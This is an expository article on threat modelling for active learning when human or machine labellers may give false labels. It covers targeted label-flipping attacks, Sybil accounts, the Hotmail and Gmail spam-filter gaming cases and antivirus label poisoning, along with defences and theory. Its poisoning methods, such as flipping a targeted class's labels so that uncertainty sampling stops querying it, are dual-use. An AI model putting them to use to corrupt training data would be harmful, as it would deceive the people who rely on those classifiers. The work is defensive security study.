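# Threat modelling for machine learning that asks people for labels, when the labeller may be an adversary

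## How a learner asks for labels and what it takes on trust

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, or scans marked as healthy or diseased. Someone has to supply the labels, which is slow and expensive at scale. Labelling the ImageNet image collection took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023).

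Active learning is a way to train a model with fewer labels. In ordinary training, which the literature calls passive learning, a team labels a fixed set of examples, usually a random sample, and trains on it. In active learning, the training program (the learner) chooses which unlabelled examples to have labelled next as training proceeds. Each request is called a query, and whatever answers it is called the oracle. The oracle can be a person, a crowd of paid workers, an application's users or another model. People who pick the better of two chatbot answers play the same role in training language models. Most methods assume that the oracle is always right, as its name suggests, and this becomes a security problem when the oracle has a reason to answer falsely.

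### The query loop

Take a payments company that trains a classifier to mark transactions as fraudulent or legitimate. Every week the learner picks 1,000 transactions and sends them to a pool of 20 reviewers, who give each transaction one of the two labels. The loop runs like this:

1. New transactions go into an unlabelled pool. The company also keeps a labelled set, small at first, on which it has trained a first model.
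2. An acquisition function scores every transaction in the pool for how useful its label would be, and the learner takes the top 1,000. One simple rule, uncertainty sampling, favours the examples about which the current model is least certain. A transaction with an estimated fraud probability of 0.51 goes to the reviewers; one at 0.99 does not.
3. The reviewers answer. In the simplest arrangement each transaction goes to one reviewer, so each reviewer answers 50 queries a week, or 5% of the total.
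4. Software aggregates the answers into one label per transaction. If several reviewers saw the same transaction, a majority vote is the usual method.
5. The labelled transactions join the labelled set, and the company retrains the model.
6. The new model changes the scores in the pool, and so changes which 1,000 transactions come next.

This is the pool-based form of active learning. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes two others. The learner may see examples one at a time and decide whether to query each as it arrives, or it may make up its own examples. Settles notes that in all three forms, the learner usually simply adds the newly labelled example to the labelled set and continues training as normal.

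Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. In a toy problem with 400 points in two overlapping clusters, Settles trained one model on labels for 30 randomly chosen points and another on labels for 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling. Accuracy was 0.7 with random choice and 0.9 with uncertainty sampling. In a similar comparison on real text, where the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 new labels was 0.730 with random choice and 0.810 with uncertainty sampling.

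Zhu gives the standard example of why it helps a learner to choose which points get labelled. Suppose that every transaction above some unknown amount is fraudulent and every one below it is legitimate. A passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to place the cut-off with an error of at most ε. An active learner can query the middle of the range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. This takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels, so ten queries are enough for 1,000 transactions sorted by amount.

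### What happens when the answers are wrong

Those ten queries are enough only if all ten answers are true. Suppose the real cut-off is at transaction 300 and a reviewer lies once, on the first query, by calling transaction 500 legitimate. The learner then permanently discards the lower half of the range. Its other nine queries all fall above 500, honest reviewers answer "fraud" to every one, and the cut-off ends up just above 500. About 200 fraudulent transactions are now classed as legitimate. The nine honest answers are consistent with the lie, so nobody could detect it from the labels alone. If the company had labelled all 1,000 transactions, the same lie would have had almost no effect, because a cut-off at 500 would contradict about 200 other labels.

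Most of the field does not consider that the labeller, or oracle, may be an adversary. The oracle "is usually assumed to provide accurate, ground-truth labels", according to a footnote in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences. Some researchers allow for mistakes, but not deliberate ones. *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (2023) lists several such designs: a pair of oracles, one always right and the other wrong with a fixed probability; an oracle that errs on examples where a predictor has low confidence; and an oracle that may decline to answer.

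Even honest people do not seem to err at random. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, paid crowd workers to label 3,000 texts from each of three datasets. Average accuracy was 74.1% on news articles, 78.6% on consumer complaints and 56.5% on film plots, and workers declined to label between 3% and 8% of the texts. On 89 of the news articles all ten workers gave a wrong label, so a majority vote could not have corrected the error. If the workers' errors had been independent, the expected number of such articles would be far below one. Some of the 89 may be mistakes in the benchmark, but the result is hard to reconcile with an oracle that errs at random.

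Random labelling errors reduce the savings from active learning. Zhu cites a classical lower bound showing that under heavy noise it does no better than passive learning. The company would then lose its savings in labels, but it could still buy more and get a sound classifier. Deliberate errors can also leave it without a sound classifier. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) show how in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, which names fraud detection as a use and malicious crowd workers as a source of false labels. They study RobustCAL, a standard algorithm that keeps a set of candidate classifiers, requests a label only where the candidates disagree, and periodically drops those that make too many more errors than the best one. False labels can cause it to drop the truly best classifier. The remaining candidates may then agree on exactly the examples that would expose the mistake, so the learner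 never queries them and may not recover even if the attacker stops. In passive learning, the effect fades as honest labels accumulate. The extra error is roughly R\*C/n, where C is the total amount of corruption, n the number of examples and R\* the error rate of the best available classifier.

Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm to repair this. It uses estimated gaps between candidates to decide which labels to request, and it needs no advance estimate of the corruption. It limits the extra error to about C/n but requires roughly C additional labels. The guarantee is theoretical, since they concede that the algorithm is not computationally efficient. It also covers only an attacker who plans all the corruption before the first example arrives, who is easier to defend against than a reviewer who can watch the classifier change from week to week.

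Predictable queries make matters worse. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that an attacker who can corrupt a fraction η of a pool of m examples, and work out what the learner will query, may be able to make the first ηm queries all hit corrupted examples. If the company's pool held 100,000 transactions, such an attacker could fill a week of queries by corrupting 1% of them.

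A fixed training set is a poor alternative for a fraud team. *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014) argues that security work needs active learning more than most fields do, because attackers keep changing their methods and the classifier needs a steady supply of new labels.

### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model states which attacker a system should withstand, and under what conditions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivial to refute. They divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and treat budget as a limit on capabilities. For labels, it helps to list budget separately, because controlling the answers of one reviewer in 20 is very different from controlling those of eleven, a majority.

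In the fraud example, the attacker wants one kind of fraud, say false refunds through newly opened merchant accounts, to pass as legitimate. The attacker also wants everything else to keep working, since a general drop in accuracy would bring an investigation. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies attacks that force errors on particular instances and leave overall performance alone. Making a classifier useless takes far more false labels. In *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) report that for one family of binary classifiers the attacker had to flip about 40% of the labels at random, or 30% when choosing examples that the model classified with confidence.

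Capabilities are the actions open to the attacker, such as changing certain reviewers' answers but not the transactions. A threat model has to limit them because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker without limits could alter the model's parameters, and no check on labels would help against that.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sets out the range of attacker knowledge considered in the literature, from "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the model and its defences, to "no-box" attackers, who know nothing and have no direct access. The safe default is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. Here, that means assuming that reviewers know the acquisition function and the aggregation rule. The company may still keep a small secret if it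 can easily replace the secret and nobody can extract it by probing the system. For example, it could mix in transactions whose true label it already has and keep secret which ones they are. Choosing them at random each week could meet both conditions, but a fixed list would fail once two reviewers compared the transactions they had been given.

An attacker's budget can be measured in several units. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) limits the number of altered training samples to n. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses a share of the training set, typically about 1%, which would be ten labels for one week of the fraud loop. A budget can also be money. In an example from *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), an attacker corrupts the training data but still fails because they can't afford the advertising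 space that the second step requires.

Papernot and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if an attacker can alter more than a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples. For 90% accuracy, the limit is about 9%. A group as small as two dishonest reviewers out of 20 would exceed it by supplying 10% of the labels. The bound assumes the attacker can rewrite whole examples, so it may be too pessimistic for one who can only change labels.

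A complete threat model can be short. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), the attacker can only flip training labels. The attacker knows what type of model the victim will fit, but not the training procedure, the loss function or the weights, and succeeds if the trained model gives one chosen test point the label the attacker wants. Changing any of these assumptions creates a different problem, and the results do not carry over to it. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues that attack success rates are meaningless without a threat model and cannot be compared between different ones.

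### What the threat model assumes to be safe

Every threat model also includes assumptions, stated or not, about what the attacker cannot affect. A mistake in these assumptions does more damage than a mistake about the attacker's budget, because nobody tests the things assumed to be safe.

Internet security offers a precedent. In *Security Considerations Guidelines*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) set out a threat model for the IETF, the body that writes the Internet's technical standards. According to the IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, it assumed that the computers at the two ends of a connection "have not themselves been compromised", because protection is extraordinarily difficult once they have been. Designers therefore concentrated on the connection itself. In a later draft, Arkko judges that a threat model confined to communications is becoming outdated.

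Active learning has made much the same assumption about the labeller. The remedy is to write the assumption down where a reader can challenge it. ISO/IEC 15408-1 (2022), the international standard for evaluating IT security, requires something similar by giving assumptions their own heading, beside threats and organisational policies. An entry for the fraud classifier might read: "The labelling firm delivers the answers that its reviewers gave." A reader could then challenge the entry by asking how the company knows this.

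### The other meaning of "oracle attack"

Security writers also use "oracle attack" to mean probing a finished model with carefully chosen inputs and learning about it from the outputs, as Papernot and colleagues do. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, use the term for copying a model in this way, for finding out whether a given person's record was in the training data (membership inference), and for reconstructing the training data (model inversion). In these attacks the victim's model is the oracle and the attacker queries it, whereas in active learning the victim sends the queries and the attacker may be the one who answers. Isaac and Reno recommend limiting how many queries an outsider can submit, which does not protect a learner from a labeller who lies.

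### Where a label can change in the fraud loop

Suppose one outside firm employs all 20 reviewers and each transaction gets one answer. The reviewer logs in to an account and answers, the firm delivers the answers, the company stores them, and a program turns them into training labels. A label can change at any of these points.

| Place | How a label changes there | Labels within reach each week |
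|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The reviewer gives a false answer | 50 |
| Account | Someone else logs in as the reviewer and answers | 50 per account |
| Labelling firm | A manager or the firm's software alters answers before delivery | Up to 1,000 |
| Label store | An intruder or an employee edits the database | 1,000, plus those of all earlier weeks |
| Aggregation | Someone alters the rule that turns answers into labels, for example so that a refusal to answer counts as "legitimate" | Up to 1,000 |

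The last column shows why the five are separated. Isaac and Reno note that a few malicious values need not spoil retraining if feedback comes from many sources, but an attacker who compromises the feedback channel can inject or alter any data. A company that vets its reviewers but leaves the label store open is still exposed to the more damaging attack.

Suppose 40 of the week's 1,000 transactions are refunds of the kind the attacker cares about, all of them fraudulent. If the company assigns transactions at random, one corrupt reviewer will see about two of them, but someone with access to the label store can flip all 40. Flipping 4% of the week's labels leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, but these are the only labels the classifier gets that week for this kind of fraud. After a few such weeks, the model may classify these refunds as legitimate with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling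 then stops selecting them, so honest reviewers no longer see them.

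## Establishing who the oracle is

The payments company sees only an account name and a list of answers for each of its 20 reviewers. It has to work out who could be behind an account before it considers what a dishonest reviewer could do. If an attacker can become an oracle by opening a free e-mail account, a thousand false answers may take very little money or effort. If the attacker first has to get a job at the labelling firm, or corrupt someone who has one, each false answer takes more and leaves evidence.

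### Kinds of oracle

| Oracle | Who can become one | What ties an answer to a person | Who gains from a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house expert | Someone the company hires | Staff records, a staff login, colleagues who know the expert | The expert, through a bribe or by hiding their own fraud |
| Labelling-firm employee | Someone the firm or its subcontractor hires | The firm's records, which the company may never see | The employee, through a bribe or by getting paid for careless work |
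| Anonymous crowd worker | Anyone who gets through the platform's sign-up | A platform account and a way to receive money | The worker, who earns more per hour by guessing |
| Ordinary user pressing a report or rating button | Anyone who opens an account | An account, perhaps with nothing behind it but an e-mail address | A spammer whose mail gets through, or a competitor of whoever gets reported |
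| Automated labeller | The supplier of the model or engine | A vendor's name or an access key | The supplier, or an outsider who controls what the labeller sees |

When a company uses a labelling firm, only the firm can link each answer to a person. The company has to take the firm's word that, for example, account 14 belongs to one employee and that the same employee used it all week.

With crowd workers, there may be nothing tying a label to a known person. Totakura and colleagues hired theirs through Upwork, a freelancing site, and opened the job to anyone eligible who could read English. They recorded nothing about who the workers were. Before paying, they checked only that each text had a valid label or a zero for "unsure", and chatbot answers would also pass that check. All ten workers got the same 89 news articles wrong. Some of these errors could therefore come from copying one source,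 but this is hard to tell without identity records.

Known people can also cost less than they seem to. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" means one person or several, discarded 23 of its 41 crowd workers for inattention and poor work. Discarding them raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, while students recruited locally cost $68.75. The students were also right more often, at 80.8% against 68.5% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, but the pilot was too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

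### The right person lies

Sometimes an employee using their own account deliberately gives a false label, which an identity check cannot detect.

Someone running refund fraud has a reason to bribe reviewers, but under random assignment each reviewer handles only about two of the week's 40 false refunds. An attacker who wants to reach half of them needs to bribe about ten reviewers. A reviewer could also lie to hurt someone, for instance by marking a rival merchant's honest sales as fraud. Google has seen attacks of this kind on ratings. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to drag down CNN's app in the app stores. People can leave such ratings from their own genuine accounts.

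Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback arranged it. Attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to hide their own activity, or to get those people punished. If one merchant's refunds keep passing as legitimate, that alone does not show the merchant paid a reviewer.

An identity check cannot prevent this failure, but if the label store keeps the reviewer's name with every answer, the company can later find everything a corrupt reviewer labelled and have someone else label it again. Background checks, and a rule that reviewers declare any links to merchants, may also keep out some people with a motive. The company still has to distinguish lies from mistakes. Honest reviewers also get some transactions wrong, so a few false labels don't prove that a reviewer is corrupt. Gold questions, whose answers the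 company already knows, can measure how often a reviewer is wrong but not why.

### Someone else uses the account

Accounts on crowd platforms change hands. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation by Litman, who found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker identification numbers for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). He also found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little or no English and wanted the survey money.

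Someone who buys an account also gets its reputation, which weakens the common safeguard of filtering labellers by approval rate. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform built for academic research. Both samples admitted only participants based in the United States with an approval rate above 98%. On MTurk, 20 of the 49 participants had internet addresses that were identical except for the last of their four numbers. None of the 50 on Prolific did. The approval requirement had not kept out these 20, who may have been several people working together or one person using several accounts.

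Account theft has the same effect without the owner's consent. Web mail providers learn partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) reports that spammers used bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts. The spammers' messages then entered the filter's data as legitimate mail, and the addresses that sent them stayed in use longer. A method that groups accounts by voting behaviour found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts in four months of voting data from one large provider, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Stricter sign-up checks would not have kept these voters out, because the accounts belonged to real users.

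Checking identity documents at sign-up establishes who opened an account. The company needs a further check at each login, such as a security key issued to one person, to establish who is answering today. A key stops a thief who has only the password, but a reviewer who lends someone the account can lend the key too. Preventing that requires a supervised office or repeated face checks, which cost money and intrude on honest reviewers.

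### One party holds many accounts

Sybil identities are accounts that one party runs but a system counts as separate people. They are easy to get where sign-up is open. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) cites two studies that found websites where customers pay crowd workers to create such accounts on social networks. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* describes an attacker who used 25,860 fraudulent Twitter accounts to flood political conversations after Russia's parliamentary election results. The attacker had bought thousands of the accounts on an existing market. The accounts sent 440,793 tweets, an average of 17 each, so a limit on tweets per account would have had to be very tight to stop them.

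The best-known use of Sybil identities to supply false labels is probably the Hotmail case. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks on Hotmail. Scarrow, Microsoft's general manager of safety services, alleged in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (2010) that the defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate, so that the filter would learn to let it through. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports that an associate of Mizhen argued the messages could not be spam, because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. If Microsoft was right, those users were people the defendants had hired, and their false labels served both to mislead the filter and to defend the sender.

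Bursztein reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, all by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". His first remedy is to prevent any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data, for example by capping the number of examples each user can contribute. The cap works only if each account belongs to a different person. With a limit of five examples per account, a spammer who owns 1,000 accounts can still contribute 5,000.

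On paid platforms, Sybil accounts can also push honest workers out. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes an attack in which one party's accounts all submit the same random answers to a task. A careful worker who answers independently then disagrees with the apparent consensus, and the platform may reject their answers. How far the colluding accounts can move the final label depends on the aggregation rule. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) show that if honest raters may be a minority, the organiser needs some ratings of its own to tell honest raters from dishonest ones.

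The usual controls are a document check that allows one account per person, a rule against two accounts sharing a bank account, and a search for accounts that share devices or internet addresses. The address search would be useless for the fraud classifier if all 20 reviewers worked in one office, because honest reviewers would share an address too. Attackers can also evade an automatic detector by changing their behaviour, or corrupt the data on which it trains, according to *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of attacks on systems that detect malicious crowd workers.

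None of these controls protects against a group of real people paid by the same party. Each of the people Microsoft described could have passed a test for being human. If an outsider bribes ten of the company's reviewers, the records will correctly show ten people with one account each.

### A machine answers where a human is assumed

A reviewer may also pass the question to a language model and submit its answer. The reviewer may mean no harm, and the model may even be more accurate than the reviewer. But the company believes it has 20 oracles. If twelve of them use the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chatbot's supplier becomes an oracle that the threat model omits.

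Published estimates of how often this happens range from 0% to 35%, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), partly because studies count different things. Software agents that complete a whole study with no human involved make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a similar result from a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human had probably not written. At a thirteenth company, the study flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

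People who consult a chatbot while they work appear to be more common, though how common depends heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* flagged 4 of its 50 Prolific participants for using language models and 41 of its 49 on MTurk. The samples are small and the detection rules can err, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. People copy and paste for other reasons too, so 45% is better read as an upper limit on chatbot use by copying and pasting than as an overall rate of use. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", which could be true even if some of them use chatbots, because an identity check does not show who composed the answer.

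The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. It surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, then matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users to their work records on the platform. The matching does not rely on self-reports or text detectors. The study concluded that AI-assisted submissions are rare, that a small share of workers accounts for most of them, and that researchers routinely approve them. However, people willing to donate their chat histories may have less to hide than others, and ChatGPT histories don't show use of other chatbots. The concentration matters for a small pool because, even if the average rate is low, one heavy user among the 20 reviewers would supply 50 machine labels a week.

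Researchers who buy crowd work often suspect that language models wrote some of the answers, but don't know how to prevent it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers that they believed a language model had written. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed such answers. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those took precautions, most often a warning (67.7%) or an attention check (61.3%). Fewer disabled copying and pasting (32.3%). Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, though nobody had asked them not to.

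Some checks stop fully automated respondents much better than others. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys as a person would. It passed 99.8% of quality checks, including logic puzzles, tests of following instructions, and questions designed to be easier for a machine than for a person. Çelebi, Exley and colleagues used a video-based attention check that only 17% of AI agents passed, against 98% of Prolific respondents (summarised in *Generative Gap Filling*, 2026). The two findings are compatible, since an agent that handles text easily may still fail at video, but the second may soon be out of date as models improve. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected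 their reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another has advised the company.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns surveys and written answers, but a fraud reviewer only clicks "fraud" or "legitimate", which removes most of the clues. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed machine answers, 63.6% pointed to writing style and 43.2% to answers that were too fluent or generic, and neither clue is present in a click. Unusual speed, also mentioned by 63.6%, is still a clue, but a reviewer who uses a machine can easily wait before clicking.

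The remaining option is to control the workplace. A locked-down computer with no access to outside websites makes it harder to pass transactions to a chatbot, although a reviewer can still photograph the screen with a phone. Alternatively, the company can permit one approved model and record its answer next to the reviewer's. It would then know what share of its labels follow the model and could treat the model as a separate oracle.

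### When the labellers are antivirus engines

Some developers deliberately use machines as oracles. Developers of malware detectors, for example, often take labels from VirusTotal, which runs each submitted file through more than 70 antivirus engines. They label a file as malicious in the training data if enough engines flag it. Establishing who the oracle is then means determining how many independent sources of labels those engines represent.

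Antivirus companies license each other's engines and copy each other's verdicts. In an experiment that Kaspersky Lab made public in 2010, ten harmless files were submitted to VirusTotal with the claim that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. (Accounts differ on whether Kaspersky or a German computer magazine made the files.) Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival firm Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of all the products did, although Dr.Web never had. Fourteen such verdicts may be one verdict and thirteen copies, which has the same effect as one party submitting labels from fourteen accounts.

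Attackers have exploited these engines in practice. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a 2015 Reuters report carried by iTnews, includes an account by Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research. In March 2013 customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer code. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file, Microsoft had classed the copy as malicious, and the real printer code looked so similar that the program blocked it too. Over the following months Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered in this way. "Our systems were based on trust," he said. AVG, another antivirus company, described about four waves of such files a year for four years.

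Nobody has established who was responsible. Two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters anonymously that the company had run a campaign to mislead its rivals. Kaspersky denied this and said it had suffered such an attack itself in 2012. Reuters had no evidence connecting the company to the printer files.

A later case involved ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers found many variants on VirusTotal that someone had made from one ransomware file with a code-altering tool. Some of the variants would not run but still got the ransomware family's label.

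In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such labels on a learner in the laboratory. They hid small, recognisably malicious files inside harmless Android apps, in a folder that standard feature extractors ignore. An average of 20 antivirus engines then flagged each app, enough by common practice to label it malware. Detectors trained on data with 1% of such apps performed 15% worse at low false-positive rates. An attacker could make a detector reject one chosen harmless app by altering as little as 0.015% of the training data, or six apps in 40,000. The researchers believe they are the first to analyse this attack, but the files that Batchelder's team found in 2013 used much the same trick.

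Better authentication would not have prevented any of these cases, because every engine was genuine. A developer can still avoid counting copies as independent votes by finding out which products license the same engine and checking whether an engine tends to flag a file only after others have.

### The identity entry for the fraud classifier

Suppose the labelling firm agrees to supervised office work. The company's threat model could then contain this entry:

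1. The oracles are 20 named employees of the labelling firm. Each has one account and answers 50 queries a week. The firm uses no subcontractors for this work.
2. The firm hires the reviewers and creates their accounts. The company approves each name before the account goes live. Any manager who can create or reset accounts counts as able to control all 20.
3. Reviewers log in at the firm's office with a personal security key. The label store records the reviewer, device and time with every answer.
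4. A false answer is worth money to anyone running refund fraud. Under random assignment, reaching half of a week's false refunds takes about ten accounts.
5. Reviewers may not consult a language model. If the company later permits one, it will list the model as a separate oracle.

| Failure | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer lies | Background check, declared links to merchants, random assignment | Lies that look like ordinary mistakes |
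| Someone else uses the account | Personal security key, supervised office | A reviewer who lends the key with a supervisor's help |
| One party holds several accounts | The company matches 20 accounts to 20 people in the office | One party who pays several real reviewers |
| A machine answers | Locked-down computers, no phones at the desk | A tool that someone at the firm installs to fill in answers |

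6. The company assumes that the firm's staff records are true. It tests this twice a year by arriving unannounced and matching the people at the desks to the account names.
7. The company will rewrite this entry if the firm allows work from home, brings in a subcontractor or adds suggested answers to the review screen.

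## Specifying what a dishonest oracle can do

The threat model has to specify when the oracle answers falsely, whether it repeats the false answer, and what it knows at the time. The company cannot work out how much damage to plan for if it knows only that reviewer 14 might be corrupt. A reviewer who guesses when tired and a reviewer who lies about one merchant's refunds both produce false labels, but a check that catches one may miss the other.

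### Errors that honest people make

The company will receive lies mixed with honest mistakes, so it needs to know what honest mistakes look like. Individual crowd workers in the study by Totakura and colleagues varied around the reported averages by about 20 percentage points either way on news articles and 24 on film plots. They also tended to confuse particular classes, most often mislabelling science and technology stories as business, complaints about prepaid cards as complaints about bank accounts, and comedies as dramas. Nine of the ten workers labelled one story, about currency traders losing faith in the dollar, as business and the tenth labelled it as sport, while the benchmark classes it as world news.

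Workers earned four cents per text whether they labelled it or refused, yet on film plots they refused only about 3% of the texts and labelled roughly 40% incorrectly. Letting workers refuse evidently doesn't prevent most mistakes, perhaps because people who are wrong often feel sure.

Active learning may also raise the error rate by choosing harder examples. A rough calculation from the study's counts of queries and correct answers shows that workers labelled 71% of the news articles, 72% of the complaints and 57% of the film plots correctly when the learner picked texts at random. When it picked the texts the model was least certain about, the figures fell to 66%, 67% and 50%. The counts vary a lot from round to round, so any one of these gaps could be chance, but accuracy was lower for all three kinds of text. A company that measures its reviewers on random transactions may therefore underestimate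 how often they err on the ones the learner sends.

In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe an attempt by Lang and Baum to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits. The algorithm generated its own images and asked people to label them. A typical image was something like a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

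### The fields to fill in

Seven fields describe an oracle's behaviour. The last column fills them in for one corrupt reviewer in the fraud example.

| Field | What to state | Entry for a corrupt reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Error pattern | Random, systematic (tied to a kind of example) or targeted (chosen for their effect on the model) | Targeted at false refunds, with ordinary mistakes elsewhere |
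| Persistence | Whether the same query always gets the same answer | Persistent, since a changed answer would attract attention |
| Right to refuse | Whether the oracle may decline, and what the learner does then | May answer "unsure"; the transaction goes to another reviewer |
| Adaptation | What the oracle has seen by the time it answers | All of its own earlier queries and answers |
| Knowledge | What it knows of the model and the acquisition function | Knows that the learner uses uncertainty sampling, but cannot see the scores |
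| Number of lies | A limit per week or per training run | Up to 50 a week, of which about two fall on false refunds |
| Goal | What the attacker wants the trained model to do | Pass false refunds without a visible drop in accuracy |

Systematic and targeted errors can produce identical labels. Reviewers who honestly believe that small refunds are harmless will mark the same transactions "legitimate" as a bribed colleague would. The company can't tell the two kinds of error apart from the labels alone, so this field has to record an assumption about motive as well as any measured error rate.

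The limit on lies needs a unit. A persistent liar gives the same false answer about a transaction however often the company asks, so the natural unit is the affected transaction. For an oracle whose answers to the same question vary, the natural unit is each false answer.

### Random errors and random refusals

The mildest assumption about false answers is random classification noise, in which each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, and η is below one half. The errors therefore don't favour any kind of transaction or serve anyone's purpose. Angluin and Slonim (1994), in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, summarise a result by Angluin and Laird that learning is still possible under this noise, and that the number of labels needed grows polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η). The value of 1/(1 − 2η) is 1.7 when 20% of labels are wrong and 10 when 45% are. It grows without limit as η approaches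 one half, where labels carry no information.

If the oracle's errors are independent each time a query is repeated, the learner can also ask again. Angluin and Slonim credit Sakakibara with a general method of repeating every query until the combined answer is almost certainly right. Suppose a reviewer errs 20% of the time and the learner relies on ten answers. All ten will be right only 11% of the time. If the learner asks each question 15 times and takes the majority answer, all ten will be right 96% of the time, but it will need 150 queries instead of 10.

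Real reviewers rarely make independent errors when asked the same question again. A reviewer who misjudges a transaction on Monday will probably misjudge it on Tuesday, for the same reason. *Learning with queries corrupted by classification noise*, by Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman, studies persistent random noise, where repeating a query returns the same label, so asking fifteen times gives no more information than asking once.

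Refusals can be random and persistent too. In Angluin and Slonim's own model, the oracle has probability p of never being able to answer for a given example, and all the answers it does give are true. They test it on monotone DNF formulas, which are rules made of alternatives that each require certain features to be present, such as "a new account and a refund, or a foreign card and a late hour". Even when half the answers are missing, their algorithm finds the exact rule after an expected number of queries on the order of mn², for m alternatives and n features. It works because the learner knows which answers are missing and can ask about related examples instead.

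### When an adversary chooses the errors

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues let an adversary choose which answers go wrong. Their learner can ask two kinds of question. A membership query asks for the label of one example, like every query in the fraud loop. An equivalence query proposes a complete rule, and the reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, meaning an example that the proposed rule gets wrong. They define two faulty versions of the membership query:

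- A limited membership query returns either the true label or "I don't know".
- A malicious membership query returns either the true label or the false one, and never a refusal.

Both are persistent. The number of affected examples plus their total length is at most a bound, L. If all examples have the same length, as transactions with the same fields do, bounding their number is enough. Answers to equivalence queries are always truthful, so every counterexample is genuine.

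Their general theorem concerns classes of rules that are "polynomially closed under finite exceptions". A class is closed under finite exceptions if reversing a rule's labels on any finite set of examples gives another rule in the class. "Polynomially" adds that the new rule's length must be at most polynomial in the combined length of the old rule and the list of exceptions. Decision trees meet this condition, because one example can be reversed by extending the branch it follows until no other example shares it, then changing the label at the end. With n yes-or-no features, this adds at most n nodes. Rules that use a single cut-off on transaction amount do not meet it, because no cut-off fits if one payment in the middle of the legitimate range is relabelled "fraud".

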